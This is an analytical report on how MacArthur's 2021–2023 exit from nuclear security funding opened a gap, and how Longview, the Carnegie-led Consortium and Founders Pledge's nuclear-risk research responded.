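# The nuclear security funding gap and the effective altruist response

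## Why the MacArthur Foundation left nuclear security, and how much money went with it

Grantmakers commonly use "nuclear security" broadly, to mean all work to reduce the danger that someone will use a nuclear weapon. Governments do most of this work. Think tanks, universities and campaign groups do a small share, and many of them depend on private foundations. The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation of Chicago was one of their largest backers for about four decades. At the end of 2020, MacArthur decided to leave the field, and it made its last payments for nuclear work at the end of 2023.

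The exit soon interested donors who follow effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to find where money and careers do the most good. Effective altruists compare problems by importance (how much harm a problem does or could do), tractability (how much of it extra effort would solve) and neglectedness (how few resources it gets for its size, a sign that extra money would do more there). Losing its biggest private funder made nuclear security more neglected, regardless of its importance or tractability.

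Private money in this field buys policy research, advocacy, training and unofficial diplomacy. *Nuclear Challenges* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020), an outside evaluation that MacArthur commissioned, gives examples from the foundation's grants. MacArthur paid for 18 fellows to work on nuclear policy in Congress. When Washington and Moscow had no official talks on nuclear issues, it paid for Track 2 dialogues, in which experts or former officials of rival states meet unofficially. On Iran and North Korea, it also supported Track 1.5 dialogues, which serving officials attend, and the US government sometimes supplied questions and messages for the other side.

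Few foundations spend much on nuclear security. *AFTER EIGHT*, a retrospective by N Square, which funders set up to bring new methods into the field, lists five of the largest American peace and security funders: MacArthur, the Hewlett Foundation, Carnegie Corporation of New York, the Skoll Foundation and Ploughshares Fund. MacArthur counted at least 17 funders that gave $1 million or more a year to nuclear work between 2015 and 2018. The foundation had ranked among the top three since 2012, and first since 2016.

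### From a broad programme to a Big Bet

MacArthur set up a formal programme on international peace and security in 1984. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* retrospective reports that it spent $460 million on nuclear security over the three decades before 2015. The foundation's staff are proudest of the work it supported after the Soviet collapse. Valerie Chang, who ran the programme in its last years, said in Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* that early grantees worked with Russian counterparts on the stockpile the Soviet Union left behind, and contributed to the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped to secure and dismantle it.

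The foundation changed its approach under Julia Stasch, who took over as president in 2014. Its website listed 18 programmes at the time. She closed many of them and put the money into four "Big Bets" on climate, criminal justice, Nigeria and nuclear weapons. These were large programmes with ambitious goals and an end date. The board endorsed the nuclear Big Bet in December 2015.

The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* launch announcement focuses on highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the key ingredients of a bomb, rather than nuclear danger as a whole. The world held nearly 2,000 tons of these materials, enough to build tens of thousands more weapons. MacArthur wanted countries to stop making them and get rid of what they had. It planned to fund research and dialogues that would make officials better informed and more willing to act. The "nuclear regime" (the treaties, agreements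 and habits of restraint that limit nuclear weapons) would then be stable by 2025, allowing governments to negotiate an agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030.

After Donald Trump won the 2016 election, the foundation's board approved a shift of money in 2017 towards defending the existing nuclear regime, but the foundation largely kept its methods and expected results. By June 2020 it had made 228 grants totalling $100.8 million to 88 organisations.

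### What the evaluators examined

ORS Impact, a Seattle firm, had been the programme's evaluation partner since November 2017. It interviewed and surveyed grantees, questioned officials and outside experts, and tracked what members of Congress said and did about nuclear weapons. It mainly assessed whether progress up to mid-2020 gave a "line of sight" to the Big Bet's goals, meaning a clear likelihood of reaching them.

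The first step of the plan went well. Grantees produced credible proposals, and officials read them. There were also some concrete wins. Grantees had argued for years against a plant in South Carolina that was to turn surplus plutonium into reactor fuel. Its projected cost had grown from $1.5 billion to $30 billion, and the government closed the project in 2018. Congress began funding research into submarine reactors that run on low-enriched uranium, with $5 million a year from 2016 and $10 million in 2019. Japan publicly conceded that it needed to reduce its plutonium stockpile.

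The later steps in the chain did not follow. Gienapp and colleagues sorted gains into palliative ones, which slow a decline, stabilising ones, which stop it, and transformative ones, which reverse it. Most of the gains they found in the nuclear regime were palliative. The United States had left the Iran nuclear deal and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and was leaving the Treaty on Open Skies. Work towards a treaty to ban new production of bomb material had stalled. Between 2015 and 2019, the world's plutonium stock had risen from about 505 to 520 tons, while highly enriched uranium had fallen from about 1,370 to 1,315 tons, a change smaller than the error in the estimate. The number of nuclear states had not grown, but the evaluators could not link this to the grants. They judged the regime considerably weaker than when the Big Bet began, and saw no clear path to the goals for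 2025 or 2030.

The evaluators offered several explanations without choosing among them. One was that politics had turned hostile, and another was that the data might be too thin to show what the grants had done. A third was that the strategy had gaps: grantees could brief officials but seldom reached the heads of government who decide such matters, the grants covered too many topics to have much combined effect, and several grantees had barely known what the strategy was. The evaluators recommended repairing the strategy, with clearer targets, closer coordination among grantees and some investment in public pressure. They did not recommend leaving, and in their conclusion they still called MacArthur well placed to protect the regime.

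The 2025 date was based partly on MacArthur's assumption that stabilising the regime would take the whole term of a sympathetic US president, if voters elected one in 2020. They elected Joe Biden that November, and within weeks the foundation had decided to leave nuclear security.

### Two accounts of the decision

MacArthur told grantees by email in February 2021 that it was leaving nuclear security, and published the evaluation the same month. Its stated reason has not changed since. Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, the programme's senior staff, said they "did not see a line of sight" to the strategy's goals within the Big Bet's timeframe.

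That is a reason to end the Big Bet, and the evaluation supports it. It is a weaker reason to end all nuclear grants, which MacArthur had been making for some thirty years before it adopted those goals. On its page about the evaluation, the foundation says the study was one of several inputs to the decision and did not assess the wider nuclear field or grantees' work in general. It calls any broader reading "a misuse of this report".

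A rival account appeared three years later in a comment on an online forum. In May 2024, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the effective altruist careers charity 80,000 Hours, had appealed there for new nuclear donors in *Nuclear security seems like an interesting funding gap* (Todd, 2024). One reader replied that some experts thought MacArthur had left because its money achieved too little. Christian Ruhl, who researched nuclear giving at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their donations, disagreed. He said the evaluation covered only MacArthur's late bet on bomb material, not its long record of nuclear grants. His "understanding" was that internal politics and shifting priorities, not impact, drove the full withdrawal. He gave no source, and he was himself trying to interest donors in the field.

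Still, the circumstances tend to support his view. The programme came up for review under a new president, John Palfrey, who had succeeded Stasch in 2019, and just as Emma Belcher, who had led it for nearly a decade, left in 2020 to run Ploughshares Fund. In Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*, Palfrey emphasised renewal more than results, explaining that a foundation that never ends programmes cannot change with the times or take on different grantees. All four Big Bets were due to end anyway, though the nuclear one closed earlier than planned, according to a footnote in the foundation's later evaluation.

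Ruhl's distinction is too sharp in one respect. After 2017, much of the Big Bet went to ordinary arms control work on treaties, Congress and unofficial diplomacy, and the evaluators found no clear path to its goal there either. The evaluation therefore covered more than uranium and plutonium, though it did not judge the field as a whole. Most likely, weak results ended the Big Bet, and nobody in charge wanted to replace it with another nuclear programme.

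Bryan Bender made the news public in July 2021 in a Politico report, *‘A big blow’* (2021), which described shock among Washington's arms control groups. Two days later the director of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which MacArthur had funded for more than two decades, used the same headline for an urgent message to his readers (Tierney (2021), in *‘A big blow’*). The analyst Michael Krepon thought the timing was bad because US relations with Russia and China were strained (Krepon, in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*). Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association later objected to the standard used to judge progress. He told Inside Philanthropy that a deadline of five or ten years was unrealistic because experts had been working to end the production of bomb material since the 1960s.

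### The Capstone

Before leaving, MacArthur committed about $30 million more, from 2021 to 2023, to a final round of grants that it called the Capstone. The grants had four aims, and with them the foundation stopped pursuing specific policy results and tried instead to leave a stronger field behind. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), again with ORS Impact as evaluator, draws on interviews with 68 people and rates progress on each aim on a scale of "no", "some", "mixed" and "good".

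| Aim | Grants | Grantees | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultivate: bring new people and more diverse voices into the field | $5.5 million | 13 | Mixed |
| Innovate: challenge the theory of nuclear deterrence | $4.3 million | 5 | Some |
| Lead: limit the security risks of nuclear power as a climate solution | $3.1 million | 5 | Some |
| Preserve: give flexible support to the field's core organisations | $12.8 million | 10 | Good |

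About $4 million more went to work outside the four aims. The ratings were modest, which the evaluators attributed partly to the short time. Two years is not long to produce research that changes how people think about deterrence, and grantees themselves said the theory had not fundamentally changed. Some of the money was for bringing new people into the field, but a few grantees observed that women and people of colour who had recently entered were the first to leave, because of poor working conditions and a lack of funds.

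The "good" mark for Preserve also needs qualification. Nearly half of the ten core organisations had found some replacement money, and the others were still looking. Most of the ten doubted they could carry on as before. A couple thought their organisation or the whole field was in crisis, and a couple felt confident.

### How large the gap was

Estimates of MacArthur's share of private nuclear funding range from about a third to nearly half. Figures for the size of the whole field usually come from the Peace and Security Funding Index, which sorts grants into 24 issue areas, including nuclear issues. Candid, a nonprofit that collects grant records, compiles the index with the Peace and Security Funders Group, a network of foundations.

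MacArthur estimated that it provided around 45% of philanthropic funding for nuclear security. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) gives a lower figure of 32%, or about $15 million of $47 million a year between 2014 and 2020. Alexandra Toma directed the funders' network but wrote this report on MacArthur's exit in a personal capacity, with a grant from a fund linked to Founders Pledge.

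The choice of years may explain part of the difference. Toma averaged over seven, and single years vary wildly. A forecasting question, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, lists yearly totals from the online version of the same data:

| Year | Private nuclear funding |
|---|---|
| 2016 | $45.9 million |
| 2017 | $72.9 million |
| 2018 | $83.7 million |
| 2019 | $49.8 million |
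| 2020 | $33.5 million |
| 2021 | $27.2 million |

Foundations often award several years of support at once. The compilers may record the whole sum in the year of the award, which would explain peaks like these and make a big funder's giving appear to drop sharply the next year. Measuring MacArthur's share at the height of the Big Bet gives a higher figure than averaging it over several years.

The totals also disagree for the same year. An article on Carnegie Corporation's website cites the Index for a 2018 nuclear total of $37 million, less than half the figure in the table. Late reporting and different rules about what counts as nuclear could both produce such differences. Funders report their own grants to the Index, and anonymous donors do not appear in it. When the evaluators compared MacArthur with other funders, they took MacArthur's giving from its internal records and everyone else's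 from the Index. Some money may also be counted twice, since the Index includes public charities that make grants, and Ploughshares Fund both makes grants and receives money from MacArthur.

MacArthur's own accounts are the most reliable check. The $100.8 million covers grants from October 2014 to June 2020, or about $17.5 million a year, which is close to Toma's $15 million. A fair estimate is that the field lost $15 million to $20 million a year, out of an average of around $50 million.

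Most people repeat Toma's estimate in rounded form. By her figures, MacArthur's exit cut annual funding from $47 million to $32 million. Todd wrote that it fell from $50 million to $30 million.

Toma herself forecast a far smaller shortfall, of about $5 million a year, and wrote that the field would soon spend $42 million. Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker with ties to effective altruism, had said it expected to give around $10 million a year to nuclear work, and she subtracted this from MacArthur's $15 million. She also noted that Capstone grants of about $10 million a year would hide the loss until after 2023. Longview's money did not arrive on that scale, and without it her figures imply a shortfall of $15 million a year.

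The effect on each organisation depended less on the average than on how many other funders it had. Toma mapped the field's funding and found that MacArthur supported both the largest groups and a cluster of others with few major backers. She thought the second kind were most at risk, and she expected a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". Grantees have since reported milder and more mixed effects. Tierney had been very alarmed in 2021, but by early 2024 he told Inside Philanthropy that his centre was stable and would adjust. Rachel Bronson of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* called the wind-down disruptive. One organisation had used its last MacArthur award to draw matching funds from an individual donor, and another planned to turn its award into an endowment for a fellowship. Hard counts of closures and lost jobs are missing, so the evidence is mostly what directors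 say about their own prospects, and directors looking for new donors have reasons to sound both alarmed and financially secure.

Other funders had left before MacArthur. Toma points to the W. Alton Jones Foundation, which dissolved, and the Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative, which had already reached its final evaluation. These earlier departures help explain why MacArthur's exit could take away a third of the money.

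It is uncertain how much private funding remains. The most recent yearly totals are for 2021. The table gives $27.2 million, and a commenter on Todd's post quoted a figure of $32.1 million from Ruhl. Funders may have reported late, so the true total could be higher. But both totals should include the Capstone grants that MacArthur was still awarding that year. Todd's $30 million figure is from May 2024, but it appears to come from subtraction rather than a new count. If the 2021 totals are close to complete and no other funder has since given more, the field without MacArthur receives less than $30 million a year.

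## Longview's nuclear grants, from the FTX collapse to a shared fund, 2021 to 2026

Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors who want to do as much good as they can, and makes grants through its own funds. It began to consider nuclear grants in December 2021 because MacArthur was leaving the field. When Longview announced the programme early the next year, it argued that MacArthur's exit would leave many capable people short of support, and that this was a good time to refocus the field on its most important goals.

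Longview chose Carl Robichaud to lead the work. Until August 2021 he ran Carnegie Corporation of New York's nuclear grants programme, the second-largest in the field. Longview wanted to pair him with someone from the effective altruism community because it thought the job required a strong grasp of longtermism, the view that people today should give great weight to the far future. Matthew Gentzel later joined him. Gentzel had worked on threats from emerging technology, including at OpenAI and the US Department of Defense.

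The first grant was $1.6 million to the Council on Strategic Risks, an American security think tank. Most of it was for developing and promoting policies on which weapons to buy and how to deploy them, so that a conventional conflict would be less likely to turn nuclear. Smaller parts paid for a fellowship and for a pilot project on calculating the effects of nuclear weapons. Longview valued the council's contacts among security officials and its focus on war between the United States, Russia and China.

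Longview wrote that the programme might make grants of "up to $10 million initially", and more if it found enough good projects. It did not set a fixed budget or time period. Toma, citing the same announcement, took this to mean about $10 million a year and based her forecast of a $5 million annual shortfall on that reading. If Longview had spent $10 million over three years, the shortfall would have been nearly $12 million a year.

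### The FTX money

The programme's main prospective backer was the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund for improving humanity's long-term prospects. Its money came from the businesses of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In June 2022 the FTX Future Fund (2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including $15 million to Longview. The $15 million was for nuclear weapons policy, research on which global problems matter most, and "other longtermist issues", with no published breakdown. According to one later account, the fund intended to contribute about $10 million a year to nuclear work.

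The Future Fund made few nuclear grants directly, so Longview was its main route into the field. It counted six grants worth about $2 million under relations between great powers. It also gave $25,000 to J. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear risk expert, to write and answer forecasting questions about nuclear war.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the Future Fund's staff resigned the same day. Some researchers never received money the fund had promised them, and others tried to repay their grants before anyone could order them to, according to a Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023). In December, Longview added to its announcement that the nuclear budget was now "to be determined" and that it was looking for new funders.

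Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), the largest funder linked to effective altruism, had already given $500,000 over two years for Robichaud's grantmaking. Its *Longview Philanthropy — Nuclear Security Grantmaking* (2022) lists the award under April 2022, seven months before FTX failed. Open Philanthropy then concentrated on other risks and did not replace the funding lost in the collapse. In October 2024 it recommended almost $16 million for Longview's operating costs, but not for nuclear grants.

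Longview had two experienced nuclear grantmakers but little money for them to grant. The programme had about $500,000 to allocate in 2023 and held less than $1 million in May 2024. On Toma's figures, grants at the 2023 rate would have left about $14.5 million a year of MacArthur's giving unreplaced. A 2024 appeal to smaller donors suggested raising $3 million a year or more for the programme. Raising $3 million would still have left a gap of about $12 million a year.

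### Small donors and small grants

Longview also opened its Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund to the public. Donors can give through a platform run by Giving What We Can, an organisation that promotes effective giving. Giving What We Can does not recommend the fund, but only because it recommends funds whose managers it has evaluated, and it has not evaluated this one (Giving What We Can's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*). On the platform, Longview claims that MacArthur's exit halved the field's funding, which is a high estimate.

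Some of Longview's nuclear grants came from a second public fund, the Emerging Challenges Fund, which also covered AI and biological risks. Longview Philanthropy lists these:

| Year | Grantee | Amount | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | $52,000 | Risks of escalation |
| 2023 | Brown University and Oregon Research Institute | $20,000 | Bias in nuclear decisions |
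| 2024 | Council on Strategic Risks | $210,000 | Non-nuclear deterrence |
| 2024 | Pacific Forum | $50,000 | US–China Track 2 dialogues |

Nuclear work made up about a tenth of that fund's listed grants in 2023 and a fifth in 2024. The listed amounts understate what some projects received, because the Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund or private donors added money on Longview's advice. Longview also runs private funds for major donors and reports on them confidentially, so its public grants are only a minimum for its yearly total.

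In 2026 Longview decided to close the Emerging Challenges Fund, though its nuclear fund remains open. More than 2,000 donors had contributed to the Emerging Challenges Fund since August 2022, and it had granted over $3.5 million across all its causes. Longview's staff explain in *Emerging Challenges Fund* that a public fund takes sustained attention and that their strength is advising major donors.

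### How the nuclear fund chooses grants now

Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* says that a small circle of decision-makers and their advisers makes nuclear policy. The fund pays for work that can reach those people. Applied research produces detailed proposals that officials can pick up when politics allows. Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues keep major powers in contact when official diplomacy has stopped. Training prepares people with technical skills for government jobs.

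The fund has two main subjects. The first is how new military technology, such as AI-enabled targeting, weapons in space and better missile defence, affects deterrence and the risk of escalation. The second is competition between the nuclear powers since New START, the last major arms control treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026. For the second, Longview wants research on what arms control could look like without the treaty and how to bring reluctant governments to negotiate. It also considers proposals on other matters, including how to end a nuclear war once it has started.

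Longview says its methods have strong track records, but MacArthur used largely the same methods, and its grantees seldom reached heads of government. Longview differs more in its focus on war between major powers. Its plan to keep proposals ready for a political opening is sensible when treaties are collapsing, but hard to test. If governments ignore a proposal for five years, the idea may be poor, or the opening may not have come yet.

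### The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers

Longview gained access to more money in April 2025, when Carnegie Corporation of New York (renamed the Andrew Carnegie Foundation in 2026) launched a joint effort with other funders. They pledged up to $10.2 million over two years, including up to $4 million from Carnegie, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025). The other founding members were Longview, Founders Pledge and PAX sapiens, which runs the Open Nuclear Network research programme. An anonymous donor also contributed. Robichaud said in Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) that people might look back on this as the time the field revived.

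The Consortium is more a shared application process than a single fund. Carnegie coordinates it, and applicants can reach every member with one proposal, but each member decides which proposals to back and writes its own grant agreement. Proposals that several members support can also receive matching money, according to Open Nuclear Network's *PAX sapiens joins new philanthropic consortium to reduce nuclear risks*.

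The first call opened in June 2025, for projects costing $50,000 to $750,000 and lasting up to two years. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Call for Proposals* (2025) named five areas: new technologies, arms control and non-proliferation, open-source information and modelling, training, and crisis management. Applicants sent a concept note of up to 1,000 words, which all the members assessed. Outside experts then reviewed fuller proposals from those who advanced.

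The members received nearly 500 applications and in January 2026 announced 12 awards worth $5.44 million. The table combines Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) with its *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026), which lists the foundation's own contributions.

| Grantee | Subject | Total award | Carnegie's part |
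|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Council | Wargames on limited nuclear strikes | $680,000 | $385,000 |
| New America | Stopping escalation after a first nuclear strike | $650,000 | $400,000 |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Checking for nuclear warheads in orbit | $600,000 | $400,000 |
| University of Wisconsin–Madison | Open model of the effects of nuclear war | $491,000 | $300,000 |
| Council on Strategic Risks | Dialogue on keeping nuclear weapons out of space | $487,000 | $350,000 |
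| Verification Research, Training and Information Centre | Open-source estimate of China's nuclear programme | $473,500 | $300,000 |
| Search for Common Ground | Computer simulation of escalation | $450,000 | $450,000 |
| Inter Mediate | Crisis channels between nuclear rivals | $440,000 | $400,000 |
| Perry World House | US–China confidence-building | $385,000 | None |
| Center for a New American Security | Russian opportunism during a second war elsewhere | $317,500 | None |
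| Foreign Policy Research Institute | Nuclear escalation in orbit | $275,000 | None |
| Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | Strategic agenda between China and the West | $190,000 | None |

A quarter of the money went to three projects on nuclear weapons in space. The MIT team will study whether new technology could show if a satellite carries a nuclear warhead, which would let governments check compliance with the Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. The Wisconsin project will build an open-access model of the full range of consequences of a nuclear war. Inter Mediate will work on crisis communication between four pairs of rivals, including India and Pakistan.

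Carnegie paid about $2.99 million, or 55% of the total. It was already the field's largest private funder and might have spent much of this on nuclear work anyway. Founders Pledge backed only Inter Mediate, and Carnegie's share of that grant leaves $40,000 for Founders Pledge. Longview supported ten of the twelve projects, but each of those ten also had at least one unnamed funder, so Longview must have contributed less than $2.42 million, or about $1.2 million a year if the grants run for two years. That upper limit is more than Longview had to give in 2023, but small compared with the funding MacArthur withdrew.

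The new money is also less flexible. Toma had argued that large, multi-year, generally unrestricted grants let organisations take risks and attract talent. The Capstone had included flexible support, but the Consortium pays for defined projects. In the first call, Carnegie limited overheads to 15% and Longview normally to 10%. A think tank that lost its core support can use such a grant to hire for a project, but can spend little of it on rent or permanent salaries.

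### What $5.4 million out of $68 million means

Longview says the first round drew more than $68 million in "promising proposals" and awarded $5.4 million, about 8% of the amount requested. No applicant could ask for more than $750,000, so at least 90 proposals must have counted as promising. The unfunded requests total over $62 million. Spread over two years, that is roughly $31 million a year, about as much as some estimates give for all private nuclear funding after MacArthur left the field.

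So the field has people with plans but not enough money to carry them all out. The $68 million is a rough measure of that demand. It could overstate the need, because institutions could submit several proposals and some applicants may have found money elsewhere. But the call asked for new or expanded work, so the figure also leaves out much of what existing organisations need to keep operating.

This figure is weak evidence of how good the unfunded proposals were. Longview does not define "promising", and a concept note that passes a first reading can fail when experts examine the full plan. Longview also raises money for this work, which gives it a reason to publicise a large number. A low success rate is normal for open calls, even when funders are rich. The FTX Future Fund received over 1,700 applications to its open call in 2022 and funded 4% of them, when it had set aside more than $100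 million for another grant programme. Its reviewers thought a fifth of the applications deserved fairly close consideration, and it funded 18% of those.

The Consortium's members had pledged $10.2 million and awarded little more than half of it, keeping the rest for later. They could have funded more of the first round's proposals if they had been willing to leave less for the second. Tracking which rejected projects went ahead, and whether any proved useful, would provide better evidence.

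### The second call

The Consortium published data on who applied, what they proposed and how the members chose among them, and promised to use the lessons in its next call. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026), issued in April, has much stricter instructions. Applicants must name the people they hope to influence, describe their existing access to them, and explain how changing those people's decisions would reduce nuclear risk. The Consortium gives low priority to general awareness campaigns, meetings without a specified result, and academic publishing with no plan for its use. Training was a separate area in the first call, but training projects now need a defined route to lower risk to be competitive. The changes suggest that many first-round proposals were vague about how their work would affect policy.

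The second call offers small grants of $50,000 to $200,000 for up to two years, and large grants of up to $1 million for up to three years. The small grants are meant for experiments. Unaffiliated researchers can still apply, though the Consortium now strongly prefers applicants based at nonprofits.

The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish funder concerned with global catastrophic risks, joined in time to support this round. Its *Call for proposals to reduce nuclear risks* (2026) puts the number of first-round applications at more than 500, slightly above Carnegie's count. About $4.8 million of the original pledge remains for the second round, plus whatever the new member adds. Carnegie has about $1 million of its $4 million left, so unless it raises its commitment, the other members will have to supply most of the money. Applications closed on 29 May 2026, and decisions were due in late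 autumn or winter. The Consortium had not announced any awards by early December.

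## Founders Pledge's research on what nuclear donors should fund

Founders Pledge spent several years working out which nuclear projects donors should support before it helped found the Consortium. This work began in 2022 with a $2,000 grant from its Patient Philanthropy Fund, which invests donations for years or even centuries and spends them when an exceptional need arises. A major funder leaving an important field could be such a need, so the fund's committee asked Founders Pledge's researchers to look into MacArthur's exit.

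The researchers roughly estimated the coming shortfall at over $7 million. Giving $2,000 to a nuclear organisation would have done little to close it, so they recommended paying for Toma's report on the field's finances instead. Founders Pledge's *Explaining a small PPF grant on nuclear security* draws on her work to argue that grantees who need new money are more willing to change, so a donor who steps in after a big funder leaves can change a field's direction as well as replace lost funding.

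Christian Ruhl researched where donors should direct nuclear security funding. He wrote *Philanthropy to the Right of Boom*, about work to limit a nuclear war after the first weapon has gone off, and studied crisis hotlines. He then developed this research into a long guide for donors, *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* (Ruhl, 2023).

### What nobody knows about nuclear war

Ruhl argues that donors do not know how likely nuclear war is, how bad it would be or what would make it less likely. The only nuclear attacks took place in 1945, so there is little direct evidence. Governments also shape how dangerous their arsenals look, which makes the real danger harder to judge.

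Many estimates of the probability of nuclear war are around 1% a year. In 2019 the researcher Luisa Rodriguez combined several forecasts and expert surveys and got 1.1%. Ruhl added newer estimates to her list, combined them differently and got 0.986%.

Rodriguez used the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, while Ruhl used the geometric mean of odds. He converted each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplied the odds together, took the nth root for n forecasts, and converted the result back into a probability. This method gives less weight to a single very high forecast. For example, Martin Hellman, who has studied the risk of nuclear deterrence failing, gives a best guess of about 1% a year, with a lower bound of 0.1% and an upper bound of 10%. If those numbers came from three forecasters, their arithmetic mean would be 3.7%, but the geometric mean of their odds would give 1.03%.

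The difference between 1.1% and 0.986% is small, and the forecasts Ruhl added may explain part of it. Over 50 years at constant risk, the two figures imply a 42% and a 39% chance of nuclear war. A bigger problem is that some of the forecasts cover any use of a nuclear weapon, while others cover only a war that kills at least a million people. Ruhl acknowledges this in his appendix.

Estimates of the effects vary much more. Soot from burning cities could block sunlight and cool the planet, an effect known as nuclear winter. Several research teams have modelled the same war, in which India and Pakistan use 100 bombs the size of the one dropped on Hiroshima. Their results range from slight cooling, mostly near the poles, to global cooling of nearly 2°C.

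Ruhl thinks even disarmament might do harm. States that gave up nuclear weapons might want another deterrent, and a biological weapon could be worse because an infection can spread around the world. He points out that Britain and France lost interest in biological weapons as their nuclear forces grew, and worries that the reverse could happen. In a comment on the forum edition, *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, the reader Vasco Grilo asked whether biological programmes had grown as the world's nuclear stockpile fell from 64,000 warheads in 1986 to 9,400 in 2022.

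### Why Ruhl puts the largest wars first

Ruhl thinks donors can still set priorities, because they know that some nuclear wars would be far worse than others. He argues that the harm from a war grows faster than its size.

A 2022 study by Xia and colleagues, which Ruhl uses, estimated that a war between India and Pakistan with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs would kill 27 million people directly and could starve more than 250 million. Ruhl writes that even a sceptic who halved the famine estimate would expect more than 100 million deaths. The Hiroshima bomb killed 70,000 to 140,000 people, so if deaths rose in proportion to the number of bombs, 100 of them would kill 7 to 14 million. The largest wars might also destroy civilisation, and survivors might not be able to rebuild it.

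Grilo checked this against the Xia team's data. He found that the number of people without food rose roughly in proportion to the soot, and a linear fit explained about 97% of the variation. Across the study's scenarios, the number of warheads rises 44-fold, from 100 small ones to 4,400 larger ones, while deaths rise roughly 20-fold, from about 250 million to over 5 billion. Deaths therefore grow faster than the number of warheads between one and a hundred, but not between a hundred and several thousand.

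Ruhl expects the curve to flatten eventually. For the largest wars, his claim depends mainly on the chance that civilisation collapses, which is even harder to estimate than famine. But even if his claim is wrong, donors have reason to prefer preventing the largest wars, since 5 billion deaths are worse than 250 million.

Others worry most about the first bomb, because it would break the taboo on using nuclear weapons and might invite more attacks. Ruhl doubts that more attacks would necessarily follow. After Syria used chemical weapons in the 2010s, it faced condemnation and limited air strikes, and the use of such weapons did not become widespread.

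### From the argument to the grants

Founders Pledge uses the term "impact multiplier" for a feature of the world that makes one use of money more effective than another. Ruhl looks for multipliers that reduce the expected damage of war. He treats disarmament and arms control as possible means to that end and would not fund them for their own sake.

He would focus on the great powers because they could fight the largest wars and can influence their allies. If a nuclear terrorist attack would kill 100,000 people and an all-out war 1 billion, preventing the war would do 10,000 times as much good, other things being equal.

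Donors can also multiply the effect of their money by influencing government spending. Ruhl's example is Nunn–Lugar, the US programme to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. He estimates that Carnegie and MacArthur spent $5 million to $10 million on the work behind it, while the US government spent over $5 billion between 1992 and 2005. If the foundations deserve 10% of the credit, a $10 million investment led to $500 million in government spending, or 50 times as much. However, Nunn–Lugar is one of philanthropy's best-known successes, and the average policy grant surely achieves less. MacArthur's Big Bet, for example, brought mostly palliative gains.

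When nobody can tell which strategies work best, Ruhl looks for the ones with the least funding, because good projects there are more likely to be unfunded. He adds that the neglect has to be undeserved, since other donors may have avoided a strategy for good reason.

His last principle is "robust diversification", which he takes from Founders Pledge's climate research. A donor should combine strategies that would fail in different circumstances, including some that would still help in the worst circumstances. Most nuclear grants fund work to prevent a first nuclear strike. If prevention fails, only efforts to limit the war can still reduce the damage.

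Ruhl argues that small donors still have to choose what to fund, even if MacArthur's exit has left the whole field neglected and a large infusion of cash would matter more than careful selection. He says general organisations such as Ploughshares Fund may suit people who reject his other conclusions.

### The neglect of work to the right of boom

In Ruhl's terms, "boom" is the first use of a nuclear weapon. Work to the left of boom tries to prevent it and includes non-proliferation and much of arms control. Work to the right of boom tries to stop a small nuclear war from growing, negotiate its end, shelter people and feed the survivors. Some tools belong on both sides. Hotlines between governments, the subject of Founders Pledge's preliminary study *Call me maybe*, can help leaders prevent a war, or limit and end one that has started.

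To measure how neglected this work was, Ruhl searched the nuclear grants in the Peace and Security Funding Index, read their descriptions, and checked other funders' records. He counted doubtful cases as right of boom, so any error would probably overstate its share. He still found that it received no more than a thirtieth of the field's funding. Grilo's comments imply that about $17 million went to right-of-boom work and $513 million to left-of-boom work between 2012 and 2022. James Acton, who co-directs the Carnegie Endowment's nuclear programme, told Ruhl that he would be surprised if the share was as high as a thirtieth.

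Most of the money on Ruhl's list came from Open Philanthropy and its main backer, the foundation Good Ventures, and went largely to research on nuclear winter and on growing food after a catastrophe. Without those two funders, the share was closer to 1 percent.

Ruhl suggests that this neglect could make right-of-boom grants 30 times as effective as left-of-boom grants. That would be true only if both kinds of work were equally promising at the same level of funding, and if the value of an extra dollar were inversely proportional to the money already spent. Neither condition is known to hold. The count also leaves out government spending. US Strategic Command, which runs America's nuclear forces, plans for what to do if deterrence fails, but Ruhl could not estimate how much it spends on this because of secrecy.

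Grilo objected on different grounds, arguing that figures for past grants leave out the money that would arrive once a war began. If an all-out nuclear war has a 0.1% chance of happening each year and would prompt $1 trillion of emergency spending, the expected amount is $1 billion a year. Ruhl replied that a war could escalate faster than anyone could organise a response, that it might wipe out funders' wealth, and that new food technology and policies take years to prepare. Grilo agreed that early money probably does more good per dollar. But he calculated that if it did only 30 times as much good, preventing a nuclear war and limiting its damage would be about equally neglected. Another commenter thought the true factor was probably in the thousands. For some projects it is effectively infinite, since leaders can only use a hotline during a war if it was installed beforehand.

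### Could planning for a nuclear war make one more likely?

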